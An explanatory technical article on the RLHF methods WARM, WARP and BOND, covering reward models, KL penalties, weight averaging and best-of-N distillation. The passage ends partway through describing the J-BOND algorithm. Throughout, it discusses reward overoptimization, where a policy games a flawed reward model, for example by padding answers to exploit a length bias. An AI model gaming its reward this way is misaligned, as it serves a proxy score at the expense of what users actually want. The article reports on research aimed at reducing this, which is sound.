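# WARP and BOND: merging policies and distilling best-of-N sampling in RLHF

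## Reward overoptimization and WARM, up to January 2024

WARP and BOND, which Google DeepMind researchers published in the summer of 2024, are methods for training a language model against a learned measure of answer quality. *WARP* (Weight Averaged Rewarded Policies; Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) trains several copies of a model and averages their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *BOND* (Best-of-N Distillation; Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains one model to give on the first try the answer one would otherwise find by drawing many and keeping the best.

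### The RLHF objective

Both methods belong to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts from a network that has already learned to predict the next piece of web text. Developers first fine-tune this network on examples of instructions with good answers to produce the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. They then collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which one a person preferred, and train a reward model on these comparisons. The reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number r(x, y). Its training minimises −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, and σ the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make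 high-scoring answers more likely. In this role the language model is called the policy, a probability distribution π over answers to a prompt.

The policy does not chase the score alone. The usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT),

the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the SFT model. This divergence is an average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of a ratio: the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the SFT model. It is zero when the two models behave alike and grows as they part; with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. Ramé and colleagues give three reasons for paying it in their paper on WARP: without the penalty a policy can forget abilities from pre-training, exploit flaws in the reward model, or shrink to a narrow range of answers.

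Reward trades off against closeness to the SFT model, so a method can reach a high reward simply by lowering β or training for longer. Researchers therefore plot reward against KL and compare methods by their KL-reward Pareto fronts, which show the best reward each method reaches at each level of KL. The method with the higher front is considered better. When the plotted reward is the reward model's own score, as it normally is, a higher front shows only that the method optimizes that score more efficiently.

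### Overoptimization and best-of-N

In reward overoptimization, also called reward hacking, the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Answer length is a common example. If the longer answer was usually the better one in the training comparisons, the reward model may score longer answers higher regardless of quality, and a policy trained hard to maximize that score will pad its answers.

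Measuring the effect directly would require a very large number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of humans and treating its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and kept a tenth for validation. They used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score throughout.

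They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, with the KL penalty switched off in most runs. The other was best-of-N sampling, which involves no training at all: draw N answers from the SFT model and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. Best-of-N still shifts the distribution of answers, and if no two answers tie, its distance from the SFT model has an exact value:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

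The formula above follows from ranking the SFT model's answers by score. Let q be the share of those answers that score no higher than a given answer. Best-of-N multiplies that answer's original probability by N·q^(N−1), and averaging the logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-N returns gives the formula. The KL is about 0.2 nats for N = 2, 1.2 for N = 8, and only 5.9 for N = 1,000, so it stays low even when N is large. However, best-of-N requires a lot of computation because the model must generate N answers for every query, and BOND aims to remove this requirement.

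Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed a simple curve in d, the square root of the KL:

- for best-of-N, R = d(a − b·d);
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b·log d).

The coefficients a and b differ for each method and each proxy. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b), after which further optimization makes the answers worse. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and turns down more gently. The researchers note that this second formula cannot be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite. They chose the parabola using data only up to N = 1,000, then tested its prediction by running best-of-N up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats.

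Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance. Using a larger policy did not worsen overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its best gold score at almost the same KL as the smaller one.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same gain, so they warned against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between different algorithms. They also found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning improved the front of reward against KL when reward was measured by the proxy score, but not when it was measured by the gold score. In effect, the penalty worked like early stopping. They cautioned that this result might depend heavily on hyperparameters, the settings chosen before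 training.

Experiments of this design can measure how far the proxy departs from the gold reward model's labels, but not whether those labels match what people want. The curves are also four years old now, and they only loosely characterized the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves in a simplified model that the achievable gain grows roughly like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget. The old square-root law applies up to K ≈ log M, beyond which the data cannot support further optimization. Ten times as many comparisons would thus justify only about 2.3 more nats of KL.

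Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for its exact shape. They tested best-of-N and an idealised reweighting of sampled answers, and left actual policy training for later work.

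### Why averaging weights works at all

One response to overoptimization is to stop training sooner. WARM and WARP instead combine several trained networks into one by averaging each weight across them.

Weight averaging relies on an empirical regularity called linear mode connectivity. Without it, averaging would be expected to fail, because a neural network is not linear in its weights and the units inside a layer can be reordered without changing what the network computes. Two networks trained separately may therefore hold the same skill in different places, and their average would lose it. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues defined the property in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They measure the error along a straight line from the weights of one trained network to the weights of another. The barrier is the highest error on that line minus the average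 error of the two endpoints, and the networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero.

Networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model usually pass this test, whereas networks trained from scratch do not. The common explanation is that pre-training places the weights in a broad region of low error, and fine-tuning moves them too little to leave it. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues applied this in *Model soups* (2022). Developers normally fine-tune a model under many settings, keep the run that does best on validation data, and discard the others. Averaging the weights of several runs often gave a better model than the best single run, without extra computation when the model is in use.

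In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to RLHF. They trained one policy for each of several rewards, all from the same starting point, and then interpolated between the policies' weights. In summarization with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, interpolating between two such policies produced a range of trade-offs close to what training a separate policy for every weighting of the rewards would give.

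### WARM: averaging the reward models

In January 2024, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied weight averaging to the reward model in RLHF. Their paper, *WARM*, traces reward hacking to two weaknesses in how people build reward models.

One weakness of reward models is distribution shift. A reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while the policy keeps changing during reinforcement learning and soon writes answers unlike any in that set. The reward model's scores for these answers are unreliable and often more extreme, which pushes the policy further in the same direction. The other weakness is inconsistent labels. Human raters get tired, misread the task, or fall back on easy cues such as length, bullet points and politeness. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, raters agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

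WARM (Weight Averaged Reward Models) has a short recipe:

1. Take the SFT model and replace its output layer with one that returns a score. The developers train this new layer briefly on its own first, which keeps the later runs from drifting apart.
2. Fine-tune M reward models from this start on the same comparisons. Each run sees the data in a different order and has its own learning rate and dropout, the share of units that training switches off at random.
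3. Average the M sets of weights into one reward model, and use it as any other.

Averaging helps only if the runs differ, but they must also stay linearly connected. In a variant named Baklava, some runs start from earlier checkpoints of the same supervised fine-tuning, which makes the runs differ a little more. Averaging several checkpoints of one reward-model run worked less well, because late checkpoints are too similar and early ones are too weak.

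The older way to combine reward models is a prediction ensemble, which runs all M models on every answer and averages their scores. An ensemble needs M times the memory and computing for each answer, and reinforcement learning scores a very large number of answers. WARM needs only as much memory and computing as a single model. When the members' weights are close together, a first-order approximation predicts that the two approaches will score answers almost identically, and they came close to this on correctly labelled data.

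Weight averaging and ensembling differ in how they handle wrong labels. Ramé and colleagues explain why with a toy two-layer network in which each run either learns a given feature of the input or misses it. Let p be the probability that a run learns the feature. With very many runs, an ensemble gives the feature a weight proportional to p. Averaging the weights makes this proportional to p², because it scales the feature down twice, once in the layer that detects it and once in the layer that uses it. A feature that nine runs in ten learn is scaled by 0.81 instead of 0.9. A feature that one run in ten learns, such as a quirk that happens to fit a mislabelled pair, is scaled by 0.01 instead of 0.1. Weight averaging therefore favours the features that the runs have in common. The argument rests on strong assumptions (features are at right angles to each other, and each is either fully learned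 or absent), so it is better read as an intuition than as a theorem about real reward models.

WARM tests memorisation by swapping 25% of the training labels, training pairs of reward models on the result, and comparing weight averaging with ensembling on different parts of the data. On the swapped examples, the averaged model agreed with the false labels clearly less often than the ensemble did, so it had memorised fewer of them. It was slightly less accurate than the ensemble on correctly labelled training data and slightly more accurate on new summaries from other models, where all the accuracies for the plotted pair fall between roughly 70.8% and 71.6%. The evidence that weight averaging reduces memorisation is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it produces a more accurate reward model.

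### The summarization experiments

All the tests used one task, summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The preference labels came from a large model in the PaLM family, Google's language models at the time, instead of human raters. The model was prompted to reason before choosing, and earlier work had found that it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The WARM paper trained ten reward models from PaLM-XXS, the smallest PaLM size in the study, and ranked them by accuracy on 92,000 comparisons between summaries from other policies. "WARM with M = 6" is the average of the top six.

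They needed a measure that the policy was not optimizing, and used two. The first was a control reward model, PaLM-XS, which was the next size up, had different pre-training, and reached 80.1% accuracy on those 92,000 comparisons. The second used the large PaLM model again, this time to judge between two summaries.

The best-of-N sampling tests used N up to 8 for a PaLM policy and up to 1,000 for a policy from the older T5 family. The control model scored the summaries picked by WARM higher than those picked by either of the two best single reward models or by an ensemble of two. The judge preferred WARM's picks to a random SFT summary up to 92.5% of the time. WARM also performed best in a reconstruction of Gao and colleagues' set-up, with the control model supplying the training labels.

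In reinforcement learning with a single reward model, overoptimization was clear, as the control score rose, peaked and then collapsed while the policy moved away from the SFT model. WARM raised the peak and delayed the collapse, and averaging more models delayed it further. Going from six models to ten delayed the collapse without raising the peak, perhaps because the four added models were the weakest. The KL in these runs reached the hundreds, whereas best-of-1,000 stays under 6. WARM also did best with a smaller β than a single reward model needed, since the policy could move further from the SFT model before its answers got worse.

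The 79.4% win rate that people quote from the paper is for a policy trained with WARM (M = 6) for 3,500 steps against a policy trained with the best single reward model for 3,000 steps. At 3,500 steps, the WARM policy had the highest win rate against the SFT model of any policy in the study (99.8%). The labels were uncorrupted, and the judge was the large PaLM model.

That judge had also produced the training labels. This makes it a fair way to measure overoptimization in the sense of Gao and colleagues, which is about whether the policy still scores well with the source of the labels. Its judgments are weaker evidence of what human readers would prefer, and no human raters took part. To limit compute, the experiments used ensembles of only two models, so the results show that WARM with two models beats an ensemble of two, but not how an ensemble of six would have done.

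Weight averaging suppresses what varies between runs, so it cannot remove a bias that every run learns. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that if each reward model relies mainly on the length of a summary, the average will probably do so too. This is consistent with the p² argument, in which averaging barely reduces a flaw with p near 1. A habit that most raters share is a likely source of such flaws, because all the models in a WARM average learn from the same comparisons. An ensemble can mix reward models with different architectures and pre-training, which may not share the flaw, and disagreement among its members can warn that a score is unreliable. WARM gives up both advantages in exchange for less computation. It also changes only the reward model and leaves the training of the policy as it was, which WARP addressed five months later.

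## WARP, June 2024: averaging policies at three stages

The KL penalty guards against forgetting and reward hacking, but it also limits the reward, because a policy tied to the SFT model throughout training can only improve on it so far. Ramé and colleagues conceived WARP as a response to WARM. They averaged policies instead of reward models, at three separate stages of training, hoping to reach a higher reward at any given KL.

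### The algorithm

WARP runs in iterations. Each begins from a set of weights θ_init, which in the first iteration is the SFT model.

1. Start M training runs from θ_init, each with the prompts in a different order. Give every run its own anchor, the model to which the KL penalty ties the policy, and set the anchor to θ_init as well.
2. Train each run for T steps with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that follows the gradient of each sampled answer's log-probability, multiplied by the answer's score. The score is r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x) / π_anchor(y|x)). After every step, move the anchor slightly towards the policy.
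3. Merge the M policies into one by spherical linear interpolation (SLERP).
4. Move the merged weights part of the way back towards θ_init. This is linear interpolation towards initialization (LITI), and its result is the θ_init of the next iteration.

After the last iteration, developers can mix the SFT weights and the final merged weights in any proportion to choose the balance of reward and KL.

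### The moving anchor

The anchor is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's own weights:

θ_ema ← (1 − μ)·θ_ema + μ·θ.

With μ = 0.01, the SFT weights make up 37% of the anchor after 100 steps, but less than 1% after 500. A run lasts thousands of steps, so for most of it the penalty limits how fast the policy moves but hardly limits how far it ends up from the SFT model. BOND adopted the same kind of anchor a month later.

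Zhang and Ba (2026) make this more precise in *EMA Policy Gradient*. If the reward gradient stays constant, their equations imply that the policy eventually moves at μ/(μ + αβs) times the speed it would have without a penalty, where α is the learning rate and s measures how strongly the policy's outputs respond to a change of weights in a given direction. With a fixed anchor, μ = 0 and the policy eventually stops moving. The ratio depends on β and μ only through β/μ, so halving μ should have the same effect as doubling β. Ramé and colleagues had observed two years earlier that lowering μ from 0.01 to 0.005 and raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 had similar effects, with a marginally better front and slower training.

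WARP suggests that an EMA anchor has a second benefit. An average of recent checkpoints is often a better model than the latest checkpoint, so the anchor can act as a teacher whose predictions are worth staying close to. In runs with a fixed SFT anchor, a separately tracked EMA of the policy's weights matched or beat the policy itself on the trade-off between reward and KL.

All their experiments fine-tuned Gemma 7B, one of Google's open-weight models, on conversation prompts, with 128 prompts per batch and 9,000 steps per run unless stated otherwise. To test the anchor, they compared a run with an EMA anchor and β = 0.1 against three runs anchored to the SFT model:

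- With β = 0, the reward rose very fast, but largely through hacking. The KL reached 200 nats after about 1,000 steps, and they stopped the run there.
- With β = 0.1, the reward levelled off early, at around −0.62.
- With β = 0.01, the run matched the EMA anchor at low KL, then levelled off at around −0.46.

The run with the EMA anchor went on improving past both plateaus. (The description of this comparison gives μ as 0.1, but the general setup and an appendix both give 0.01 for all EMA runs, so 0.1 is probably a misprint.)

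Later work supports the moving anchor but not every detail of WARP's penalty. Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged 31.2% over seven question sets, and adding an EMA anchor raised this to 34.8%. Their WARP baseline, which they describe as using an EMA anchor and a KL penalty on whole answers, reached only 10.6%. They attribute the low score to the form of the penalty. WARP subtracts one KL term from the score of the complete answer, so every token (word or piece of a word) is penalized for the divergence of all the tokens after it, and these penalties accumulate in long chains of reasoning. GRPO computes the penalty token by token. The rewards in these tasks came from checking answers against known ones, so the result is weak evidence about overoptimization of a learned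 reward model.

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) tests a related idea, a reference halfway between the initial and current policies, and reports a higher reward-KL front than fixed-anchor methods on three datasets. However, it measures its own method's KL against this blended reference, which is closer to the policy than the initial model is, so the comparison favors its method.

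### Merging policies: SLERP and LERP

The moving average helps within one run, but, as with WARM, checkpoints from a single run are too alike for averaging to add much. WARP's second stage therefore merges policies from independent runs. It works on task vectors, which are the fine-tuned weights minus the weights from which fine-tuning began. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the task vectors of two runs, Ω the angle between them, and λ the share given to the second. The usual merge, linear interpolation (LERP), adds (1 − λ)·δ₁ + λ·δ₂ to θ_init. SLERP, a formula from computer animation, adds

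sin((1 − λ)Ω)/sin Ω · δ₁ + sin(λΩ)/sin Ω · δ₂.

WARP applies this separately to each of the 28 layers of Gemma 7B, because the angle differs from layer to layer.

SLERP and LERP differ in the length of the merged vector. For two task vectors of length 1 at a right angle, with λ = 0.5, LERP gives each a weight of 0.5, so the merged vector has length √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.707. SLERP gives each a weight of sin 45° / sin 90° = 0.707, so the length is √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1. In general, if both vectors have length l and the angle between them is Ω, SLERP preserves the length, while LERP shortens it to l·√(1 − 2(1 − cos Ω)(λ − λ²)).

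As a rough estimate, suppose each task vector alone raises the reward by a, the two contributions add up, and KL grows with the square of the distance from θ_init. LERP then keeps the reward gain at a and halves the KL, while SLERP leaves the KL unchanged and raises the gain to 1.41a. The experiments showed the same pattern. LERP mainly lowered the KL, while SLERP produced a merged policy that scored higher than either of the two it came from, at slightly higher KL. The best SLERP result came at λ = 0.5 after the full 9,000 steps.

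For an equal merge of two policies, though, the SLERP and LERP vectors differ only in length. SLERP's vector is LERP's divided by cos(Ω/2), so at a right angle it is 1.41 times as long. Averaging linearly and then extending the result would give almost the same model. Ramé and colleagues tried such extrapolation, up to twice the merged vector. It performed like SLERP at low KL but worse at high KL. The geometry does not predict that gap, which may come from layers whose angles differ. Ramé and colleagues also note that SLERP has a practical advantage. Its full step has the same length however many policies are merged, so a setting chosen for LITI still gives the same step length when that number changes.

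With more than two policies, WARP merges them one after another, which weights them slightly unequally and makes the order matter. For three task vectors at right angles, the first two each get a weight of 0.61 and the third gets 0.5. Ramé and colleagues call the procedure "certainly suboptimal", but results varied little over five repetitions. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) also distinguishes merging in sequence from merging jointly. It describes a language model built by merging three experts, each trained by reinforcement learning for a different kind of request.

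### Why the angles are close to 90°

How much SLERP and LERP differ depends on the angle between the task vectors, and the two formulas would agree if the vectors pointed the same way. In Gemma 7B, the task vectors of separate runs were close to orthogonal in every layer, even though the runs used the same reward model and prompts and differed only in prompt order. Earlier work on supervised fine-tuning had found angles between 40° and 80°. The WARP paper tentatively attributes the difference to each policy learning from its own answers, which soon differ between runs, whereas supervised runs all imitate the same target texts. The full weights of the two policies are almost parallel because fine-tuning changes them so little, so applying SLERP to them gives practically the same result as LERP.

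Two papers from 2026 found similar angles between policies trained on different tasks. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* reports an average cosine of about 10⁻⁵ between reinforcement learning updates, against roughly 0.1 to 1 for supervised ones. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon trained two specialists from Qwen3-8B on easier and harder digital-assistant tasks and measured cosines of 0.06 to 0.10 (angles of about 84° to 87°). Two random directions in a space of billions of dimensions are also almost orthogonal, so McClendon compared these values with those for random updates of the same shape. The trained vectors shared a small but real component, which grew during training.

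Near-orthogonality does not guarantee that two policies merge well. McClendon notes that a cosine taken over all weights can be small even when the directions that matter most for behaviour overlap. The merged specialists matched a jointly trained model on 168 test tasks, but no difference between the trained models was statistically significant at that sample size. *Sparsity Curse* (2026), by contrast, reports that every standard merging method it tried, including linear averaging, made models trained by reinforcement learning worse. WARP's case is easier than either of these because its policies are trained on the same reward and the same set of prompts.

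### Moving back towards the start

LITI, the third stage, draws a straight line in weight space:

θ_η = (1 − η)·θ_init + η·θ_slerp.

At η = 1 the result is the merged policy, with high reward and high KL. At η = 0 it is the starting point. Ramé and colleagues argue that the models in between beat a proportional trade, so that giving up 30% of the reward gain saves more than 30% of the KL. The argument needs two inequalities. Writing KL(η) and r(η) for the KL and reward at each point, and taking the SFT model as the starting point, they are:

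- KL(η) ≤ η·KL(1);
- r(η) ≥ (1 − η)·r(0) + η·r(1).

If both conditions hold, every model on the path lies above and to the left of the matching point on the straight line from the SFT model to the merged policy.

The proof of the first inequality uses the standard result that KL is convex, so a policy that mixes the probabilities of two others has a KL no greater than the same mixture of their KLs. But LITI mixes weights, so the proof also assumes that the network's predictions change linearly with its weights over the range of fine-tuning. Even with that assumption, the proof has a gap, because a language model converts scores into probabilities with a nonlinear function, and averaging the scores does not average the probabilities. The second inequality is an unproved assumption based on measured rewards.

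In the measurements, the reward curve bent as assumed, and the KL was convex in η but almost linear. Most of the advantage over the straight line therefore came from the bend in the reward curve, which has not been proven. The straight line is also a weak baseline, since ordinary training traces a curve that may lie above it too. The more useful finding is that, in the experiments, models along the LITI path had higher reward at equal KL than the checkpoints of the two training runs they were built from.

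Most of this gain depended on merging policies before applying LITI. Applying LITI to a single policy gave a much smaller improvement, and first averaging four late checkpoints from that run did not help. Merging more independent policies, up to five, raised the front further each time. With LERP instead of SLERP, adding policies mostly lowered the KL.

### Repeating the cycle

Ramé and colleagues then ran five iterations with two policies each, for 9,000 steps in the first iteration, 7,000 in the second and third, and 5,000 in the last two. Each new iteration started from the η = 0.3 point of the previous one. The front rose with each iteration, but by less after the first few. Starting the second iteration from η = 0.5 instead gave better results at high KL and worse results below about 65 nats. Ramé and colleagues compare η to a learning rate, where smaller steps reach a better result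 but take longer.

All of these rewards come from the reward model used to train the policies. WARM's experiments had used a second, stronger reward model as a check, but WARP could not do this because it already used the largest one available. The WARP paper acknowledges that its reward model tracks human preferences well only at low KL and can be hacked at higher KL, so it turns to other measures.

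One evaluation was a side-by-side comparison with Mistral's open-weight models on held-out prompts. A verdict of "slightly better" scored 0.5, "better" 1 and "much better" 1.5. The corresponding "worse" verdicts had negative scores, and a tie scored 0. The paper does not specify whether the judges were people, but it cites a study of language models as judges for the method.

| Policy | vs Mixtral 8x7B | vs Mistral 7B v2 | vs Mistral 7B v1 |
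|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.0 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 7B 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| One run, EMA anchor | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| WARP, iteration 1 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| WARP, iteration 2 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| WARP, iteration 3 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| WARP, iteration 4 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| WARP, iteration 5 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

A single run with the EMA anchor matched Gemma 7B 1.1, the newer of Google's two releases. Merging and two more iterations added about 0.1 to each score, a fifth of the distance between a tie and "slightly better". After the third iteration the scores stopped rising, although the front measured with the reward model kept improving. This looks like mild overoptimization. The small declines in the last two rows could easily be noise, and the paper gives no error margins for these scores.

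The other check was a set of standard benchmarks, and the third-iteration model beat Gemma 7B 1.1 on all of them. The largest gain was on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, where it scored 66.8 against 55.6. It scored 31.0 against 25.6 on MATH, which uses competition problems, and 45.4 against 39.0 on the coding test MBPP. The smallest gain was on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where it scored 57.6 against 56.4. These results are good evidence against heavy forgetting. They are weaker evidence about the effect of merging, because the table has no scores for the SFT model from which WARP started or for a single run from that model.

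### Cost, length and diversity

Three iterations of two runs take 2 × (9,000 + 7,000 + 7,000) = 46,000 training steps, about five times the 9,000 of a single run. The two runs in each iteration can proceed in parallel, and the final model needs no more computing power to use than any other of its size. Ramé and colleagues call the extra training "a feature rather than a bug" because it uses more computing power to improve alignment, much as developers had already done with pre-training. However, they did not train a single policy for 46,000 steps as a comparison, so part of the gain in the table may come from longer training alone.

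An appendix examines answer length, because writing longer answers is the best-known way to exploit a reward model. Answers grew longer as KL rose, and the third iteration wrote longer answers than the first at the same KL. Iterating therefore worsened this form of reward hacking, and a front plotted against KL does not show it. To counter this, the researchers trained one policy with a penalty of 0.0005 per unit of length and merged it with a policy trained without one. The merged policy wrote shorter answers and also had a better front, perhaps because the two runs differed more than usual. But the side-by-side scores are not corrected for length, so a judge's bias toward long answers could account for some of WARP's lead.

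In another appendix, the researchers measured diversity by drawing two answers from the same policy and comparing how similar they were. Similarity rose steadily with KL, both during ordinary training and along the LITI path. Moving back towards the SFT model thus recovers some diversity but lowers the reward.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that LITI brought steady gains over four rounds of training but could not rescue runs that had already strongly overoptimized.

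## BOND, July 2024: training a policy to match best-of-N sampling

Sessa and colleagues designed BOND to move the extra computation of best-of-N sampling from every query into training. They work out the distribution of answers that best-of-N produces, then train a policy to match it.

### The target distribution

For an answer y, let q again be the reward quantile (the share of the SFT model's answers that score no higher), and let q⁻ be the share that score strictly lower. Best-of-N returns y when all N draws score no higher than y and at least one of them is y itself. If no two different answers tie, this happens with probability q^N − (q⁻)^N, the compact form that appears in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026). The difference q − q⁻ is just π_SFT(y), so factoring the expression gives BOND's main theorem:

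π_BoN(y) = π_SFT(y) · q^(N−1) · [1 + q⁻/q + (q⁻/q)² + … + (q⁻/q)^(N−1)].

The sum in brackets corrects for repeated draws of the same answer and always lies between 1 and N. When every single answer is very unlikely, as with long texts, q⁻ almost equals q and the sum is close to N. This is the continuous case, with the factor N·q^(N−1) from which the KL formula follows. For N = 8:

- the median answer becomes 8 × 0.5⁷ = 0.06 times as likely;
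- the answer at the 90th percentile becomes 8 × 0.9⁷ = 3.8 times as likely;
- the best answer becomes 8 times as likely.

The break-even point is near the 74th percentile. When answers are short, the same answer can appear several times among the N samples, which limits how much best-of-N can raise its probability. If the SFT model already gives its best answer half the time, best-of-8 returns that answer with probability 1 − 0.5⁸ = 0.996, about twice as often rather than 8 times.

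### A reward that depends only on rank

The policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL is proportional to π_SFT(y)·exp(r(y)/β). If the reward is log q and β is 1/(N−1), this becomes π_SFT(y)·q^(N−1), which is the best-of-N distribution apart from the correction for repeats. (Including the correction adds at most (log N)/(N−1) to the reward, or 0.3 for N = 8.) Best-of-N therefore solves an ordinary RLHF problem in which the reward is the log quantile and the KL coefficient β falls as N grows, from 1 at N = 2 to 0.01 at N = 101.

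A quantile depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, so doubling every score or stretching the top of the scale doesn't change it. The logarithm makes the reward rise steeply at low quantiles and flatten at high ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the median gains 3.9, while moving from the median to the best answer gains only 0.7, so the policy learns mainly to avoid bad answers. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both features make the log quantile harder to hack than the raw score, but they do not test this.

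The conjecture is plausible for one kind of hacking. A reward model sometimes gives a strange answer an extreme score, and ordinary reinforcement learning then pushes the policy strongly toward that answer, whereas a log quantile can never exceed zero. Ranking doesn't help if the reward model puts the wrong answers on top, such as padded ones. Best-of-N did overoptimize in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an N will eventually cause overoptimization.

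Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, reached the same equivalence independently. They also proved that best-of-N gives the best possible trade-off between KL and the win rate against the original model, which is a strong reason to choose it as a target. However, the answer with the higher reward wins each comparison, so any fault in the reward model also affects the win rate.

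### Forward KL, backward KL and their mixture

KL divergence is not symmetric, so a policy can be trained to match the best-of-N distribution by minimising it in either direction. The forward divergence, KL(π_BoN ‖ π), averages over the answers that best-of-N returns. It is large if the policy gives a low probability to any of them, so minimising it pushes the policy to cover them all. This amounts to supervised fine-tuning, where N answers are drawn from the SFT model and the policy is trained on the one with the highest reward.

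The backward divergence, KL(π ‖ π_BoN), averages over the policy's own answers. It is large if the policy produces answers that best-of-N would rarely return, but it can stay small when the policy drops some of the good ones, so diversity can collapse. Its gradient is, up to a constant factor, the REINFORCE gradient for the problem above, with log q as the reward and β = 1/(N−1). To estimate q, the trainer draws several answers from the SFT model and counts how many score no higher than the policy's answer.

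BOND minimises a weighted sum of the two, a generalised Jeffreys divergence:

(1 − w)·KL(π_BoN ‖ π) + w·KL(π ‖ π_BoN).

The paper calls this weight β, but here β already stands for the KL penalty coefficient. Sessa and colleagues compared w = 0, 0.5 and 1 on XSum, a news summarization dataset, using a T5 policy and a reward model that scores whether the article supports the summary. They estimated each quantile from 16 samples during training and 32 in evaluation. With N = 8, the even mixture reduced both divergences, while training on either one alone left the other higher. The mixture also raised the log quantile about as well as pure backward KL, while pure imitation did worse. Results were similar with N = 4 and N = 16.

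Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) also found pure imitation weak in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*. When they steered a small model towards positive film reviews, fine-tuning on best-of-N winners could not reach a good balance of reward and KL.

### Iterative BOND and the question of when to stop

Choosing N in advance is hard because a small N limits the reward, while a large N makes imitation take more compute, since each training example needs N draws. A large N also magnifies errors in the estimated quantile, which the formula raises to the power N − 1.

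Iterative BOND avoids the choice by repeating a best-of-2 step. In each round, the policy learns to match the best-of-2 distribution of an anchor policy, and the trainer then replaces the anchor with the improved policy. Best-of-2 applied to a best-of-2 distribution is best-of-4, so M rounds give best-of-2^M. Ten rounds correspond to best-of-1,024, though each round needs only a best-of-2 comparison.

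On XSum, Sessa and colleagues updated the anchor every 1,000 steps and compared iterated best-of-2 and best-of-4 with fixed targets of N = 4, 8 and 16. The fixed runs levelled off, starting with the smallest N, while the iterated runs kept improving. Both kinds of run traced essentially the same curve of log quantile against KL, so iteration uses fewer samples and gets further along the curve, but does not improve the quantile at a given KL.

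Substituting N = 2^M into the KL formula gives M·log 2 − 1 + 2^(−M), so after the first few rounds each new round adds about log 2, or 0.69 nats. Sixteen rounds give N = 65,536, which is more than the largest N that Gao and colleagues tried. Nothing in the procedure makes the drift level off at a moderate distance from the SFT model, so developers who no longer choose N must choose when to stop. The paper does not spell out this inference, which assumes that the policy matches its target exactly in every round. The formula is also only an upper bound when answers can repeat, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) showed in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*. Still, the KL grew roughly linearly throughout training in the Gemma experiments, which fits the inference.

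Yang, Mei and colleagues later proved, in *Faster WIND* (2024), that iterated best-of-N converges to the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete for the higher reward, with no KL penalty. At that equilibrium, the policy gives only the answers that the reward model scores highest, which is a problem if the reward model is flawed. If each round also mixes in some of the original model, the process converges to a solution with a KL penalty. Iterative BOND has no such step, nor anything like WARP's interpolation back towards the initial model.

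### J-BOND

The practical algorithm, J-BOND, applies best-of-2 to an anchor that moves at every step. For each prompt it does the following:

1. Draw one answer y from the policy and two from the anchor, and score all three.
2. Imitate the better of the two anchor answers. This is the forward part.
3. Give y a reward of −log 16 (about −2.77) if it scores below both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise. Subtract log(π(y)/π_anchor(y)) and take a REINFORCE step. This is the backward part.
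4. Add a further KL penalty towards the anchor, with strength γ.
5. Move the anchor's weights a small fraction η towards the policy's, the same EMA update as in WARP.

The penalty of −log 16 stands in for the log quantile, which two samples are too few to estimate directly. If y has quantile q among the anchor's answers, both anchor answers score higher than y with probability (1 − q)². For a median answer, this probability is 1/4 and the log quantile is −log 2. The penalty must therefore be four times −log 2, or −log 16, for the expected reward to match the log quantile.

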